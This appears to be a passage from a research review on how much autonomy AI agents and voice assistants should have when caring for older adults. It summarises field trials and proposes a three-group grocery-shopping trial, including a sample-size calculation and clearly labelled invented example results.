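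Answers to the control item should also change when people's control over the agent changes. Researchers could test this by giving people two versions of an agent, one with a working off switch and one without, and comparing their answers. If people with and without cognitive impairment interpret an item differently, a difference in their scores may not reflect a difference in autonomy. A relative's answers would need separate validation, since a son may think his mother has more control than she does.

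An's items concern conversations more than actions, so evaluating an agent that spends money requires some extra items. Pochampally and colleagues found no existing instrument that covered single actions, so they wrote their own questions about wanting an agent to ask first and wanting to check its work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios, found that people distinguished between how much of a task an AI should do, how closely they wanted to work with it, how much it should lead, and who should have the final say. A single question about "how much control" would not separate these. For example, Mary might want the agent to do all the shopping but still want to approve the final basket.

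### Feeling in control and being in control

*Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* compares voice assistants from before and after language models, and explains how one team came to doubt that heavy use is a sign of success. Researchers had treated it as one for years. The team had placed Google Home speakers with 26 pairs, each an older adult with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, for ten weeks at a time, and counted what people said to the speakers.

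Some of the heaviest users were unhappy because they kept repeating commands that had failed. In a related 20-week study of medication reminders with seven pairs, about 38% of interactions came from misunderstandings. One person replied, "Are you sure I have not taken it?" People also asked why a reminder had arrived, rephrased their answers, or explained that their schedule had changed, which the speaker couldn't account for.

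These users had a lot of control in one sense, because the ordinary speaker did almost nothing until they spoke, but they often could not get it to do what they wanted.

The team's newer assistant, Robin, has the opposite problem because a person can benefit from it without replying. It checks in twice a day at times the user chooses. One participant asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it *just work*?" If the log shows no reply to a check-in, the person may have heard everything she needed, or she may not have been there to hear it.

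The comparison recommends prioritizing people's own accounts over usage counts. That is sensible for measuring perceived control, but people can misjudge how much control they have, as Yan's experiment with permission rules suggested.

The review *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* describes a similar gap in a trial by Persell and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 333 adults with uncontrolled high blood pressure to an AI coaching app or a simpler tracking app. After six months, the coaching group felt more confident about controlling their blood pressure, but their systolic pressure was only 2.0 points lower than the tracking group's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

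A researcher could test how much control Mary actually has by asking her to stop next Friday's order, change one regular item and find out what the agent bought last week, and recording which of these she manages without help. The researcher could also ask her to predict what the agent will order before she sees the basket. If she is usually wrong, she is poorly placed to decide what to delegate, however confident she feels. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) sets out a similar experiment, which compares how care providers expect a robot to perform with how it does perform.

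### What field trials have found

Trials in real homes are better evidence of whether care improves, but most have tested scripted speakers and reminder systems with little freedom to plan or act. Research on language models is at an earlier stage. *Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models* (Johnson, Duin and colleagues, 2026) found nine studies of such chatbots in the care of older people up to May 2025. Each had between 8 and 28 participants, and none reported objective clinical outcomes.

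The best evidence of a benefit comes from Brazil. In *Interactive Virtual Assistant for Health Promotion Among Older Adults*, Matzenbacher, da Costa and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 112 people aged 65 and over with type 2 diabetes to usual care or to a smart speaker with medication reminders, glucose-test reminders and health tips. After 12 weeks, the speaker group scored 1.28 points lower on a 20-point scale of mental distress (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 2.51). Their average blood sugar, measured by the HbA1c test, was also lower (7.56% against 8.03%), but the researchers treat this as a lead for further study because they examined many secondary outcomes. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected how they rated their distress.

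Results for people with cognitive impairment are less clear. *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* (Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice assistant with 15 Australians who had dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The assistant was programmed around goals they had chosen with a psychologist, such as remembering appointments. After 12 weeks, nine of the 15 had met or exceeded their goals. The 15 people in the comparison group had not set goals, so it is unclear how many would have met them without the device. The assistant group used more memory strategies, but the groups did not differ significantly in mood, daily functioning or caregiver burden. Users rated the system's usability at 56 out of 100, which the researchers call marginally acceptable.

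Caregiver burden also barely changed in a South Korean programme. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (Jang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 people for six months with daily check-ins from a speaker, automated phone calls and follow-up by health centre staff. Average burden fell from 17.1 to 16.2 on an 88-point scale, which could easily be chance, although caregivers felt less alone in providing support. The older adults' scores on a quality-of-life scale that includes control and autonomy rose by 1.5 points out of 57, but the study had no comparison group, so the rise cannot be credited to the programme. People triggered the emergency function three times, all false alarms caused by misheard speech.

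A low caregiver burden score can also hide a loss for the older person. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten pairs of older adults with cognitive decline and their caregivers. Many of the older adults had given up some daily tasks to spare their caregivers, and their own quality of life suffered. If an agent's trial recorded only the caregiver's hours, a mother's decision to stop asking for lifts would be counted as an improvement.

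Larger projects have shown that automated phone calls can collect health data and support follow-up care. According to *AI Voice Agents Improve Blood Pressure Reporting in Older Adults*, an AI voice agent tried to contact 2,000 people with an average age of 72, reached 85% of them and obtained suitable blood pressure readings from 60%. *Current Management of Resistant Hypertension in Patients with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* explains that a clinician reviewed the readings and that uncontrolled blood pressure led to a referral. In *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, a randomised trial of AI-supported follow-up, 86.4% of the AI group attended outpatient follow-up, compared with 72.6% of the control group, even though only about half of the AI's calls connected.

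More readings and appointments do not always improve health. ReachMD's *Evaluating Proactive Care Coordination Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2026) reports a trial of 400 older Americans with heart disease or risk factors for it, whose care was split among many providers. Offering them care coordination before a crisis did not reduce emergency visits or hospital stays. Many who declined said they were already coordinating their own care. The report does not mention AI, but an agent that did the same job perfectly might have had the same result.

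These trials often exclude the people most likely to struggle with an agent. Jang and colleagues excluded 59 people for cognitive impairment and 128 for hearing loss, together more than took part. *Evaluating Older Adults’ Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions*, a 12-week pilot with voice assistants, excluded anyone with memory loss. Longer studies of very old people are possible, though. In *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis kept a robot at home for a year and a half.

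One small study came close to varying a single stage. Lee, Weakley and colleagues (2026), in *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring*, installed two sets of the same type of vibration sensor for a week in the home of an 88-year-old woman with dementia. A language model chose the positions for one set, and her son chose them for the other. One home is too few to show who chooses better, but the design is worth copying. In an earlier home, an 84-year-old woman had unplugged the sensors despite written requests not to, and could not remember doing it.

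### A trial that could choose a level

None of these trials compared two levels of agent autonomy over months of ordinary use. The table-setting experiment compared levels, but only for a few minutes in a laboratory. A trial that could help a family choose a level would take one task and vary what the agent is allowed to do at one stage.

Weekly grocery shopping is a good candidate because mistakes are common enough to count and seldom dangerous. The trial could have three groups:

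- **Asks first:** the agent fills the basket and waits for approval before ordering.
- **Orders, then reports:** the agent places the order and immediately sends the same list of items.
- **No agent:** people carry on with their present arrangements.

The two agents would use the same model, shops and spending limit, and people could cancel any order until that evening. Both agents would collect the same data and send relatives the same reports, so that monitoring and decision-making would not change together as they did in Huang's vignettes. Researchers would also need to record how closely families keep watch, because an agent can change that. One caregiver quoted in *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults* said of a voice assistant's reminders, "I don't have to watch over Grandpa all the time." If relatives watch less closely with one agent than with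 the other, that may explain the difference in results.

The trial should include people with and without cognitive impairment and randomise each group separately. It should provide captions or louder speech for people with hearing loss instead of excluding them. All participants would need to be able to consent, and researchers would need to check their consent again during the trial.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
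|---|---|
| Errors | Compare deliveries with what the person wanted, and count wanted orders that nobody placed |
| Corrections | Record who noticed each mistake, when, and whether they could still fix it |
| Caregiver workload | Keep a diary of minutes spent, including time answering the agent, and note any tasks the older person has given up |
| Retained skills | Ask the person to do a week's shopping without the agent at the start, at six months and at a year |
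| Perceived autonomy | Use a validated version of An's items, along with Huang's questions about feeling replaced |
| Actual control | Ask the person to stop an order, change an item and find last week's purchases |
| Care | Check whether there is suitable food in the house and whether the person has missed meals |

Researchers should also log technical problems. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends recording false alarms per day and how long the system takes to recover from a fault. Otherwise, a bad internet connection could make one level of autonomy look worse than the other.

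Such a trial would be larger than most of those above. Huang's two vignettes produced a difference of 0.42 standard deviations in perceived autonomy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.42² ≈ 89 people per group.

If one in five people dropped out, researchers would need to recruit about 112 per group, or 336 altogether. Testing whether the effect differs between people with and without impairment would take roughly four times as many, if that difference were as large as the effect itself. Having each person try both agents for a few months would reduce the number needed, but it would make the measure of retained skills unreliable, because any skill lost with the first agent would still be missing with the second.

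The results might still not point to one winner. Suppose the trial produced these invented figures for every 100 weeks of shopping:

| | Asks first | Orders, then reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted orders placed | 2 | 8 |
| Unwanted orders cancelled in time | 0 | 6 |
| Wanted orders missed because nobody answered | 5 | 0 |
| Problems left | 7 | 2 |

Ordering first leaves two problems instead of seven, but this advantage depends on someone cancelling unwanted orders. If the corrections log showed that daughters had made five of the six cancellations, a woman with no daughter to check her orders could expect seven problems with either agent. Her choice would then depend on whether she minded an unwanted delivery more than an empty fridge. For a purchase that nobody can cancel, the agent that orders first would leave eight problems, so its good result with groceries would not justify letting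 it book a non-refundable trip.
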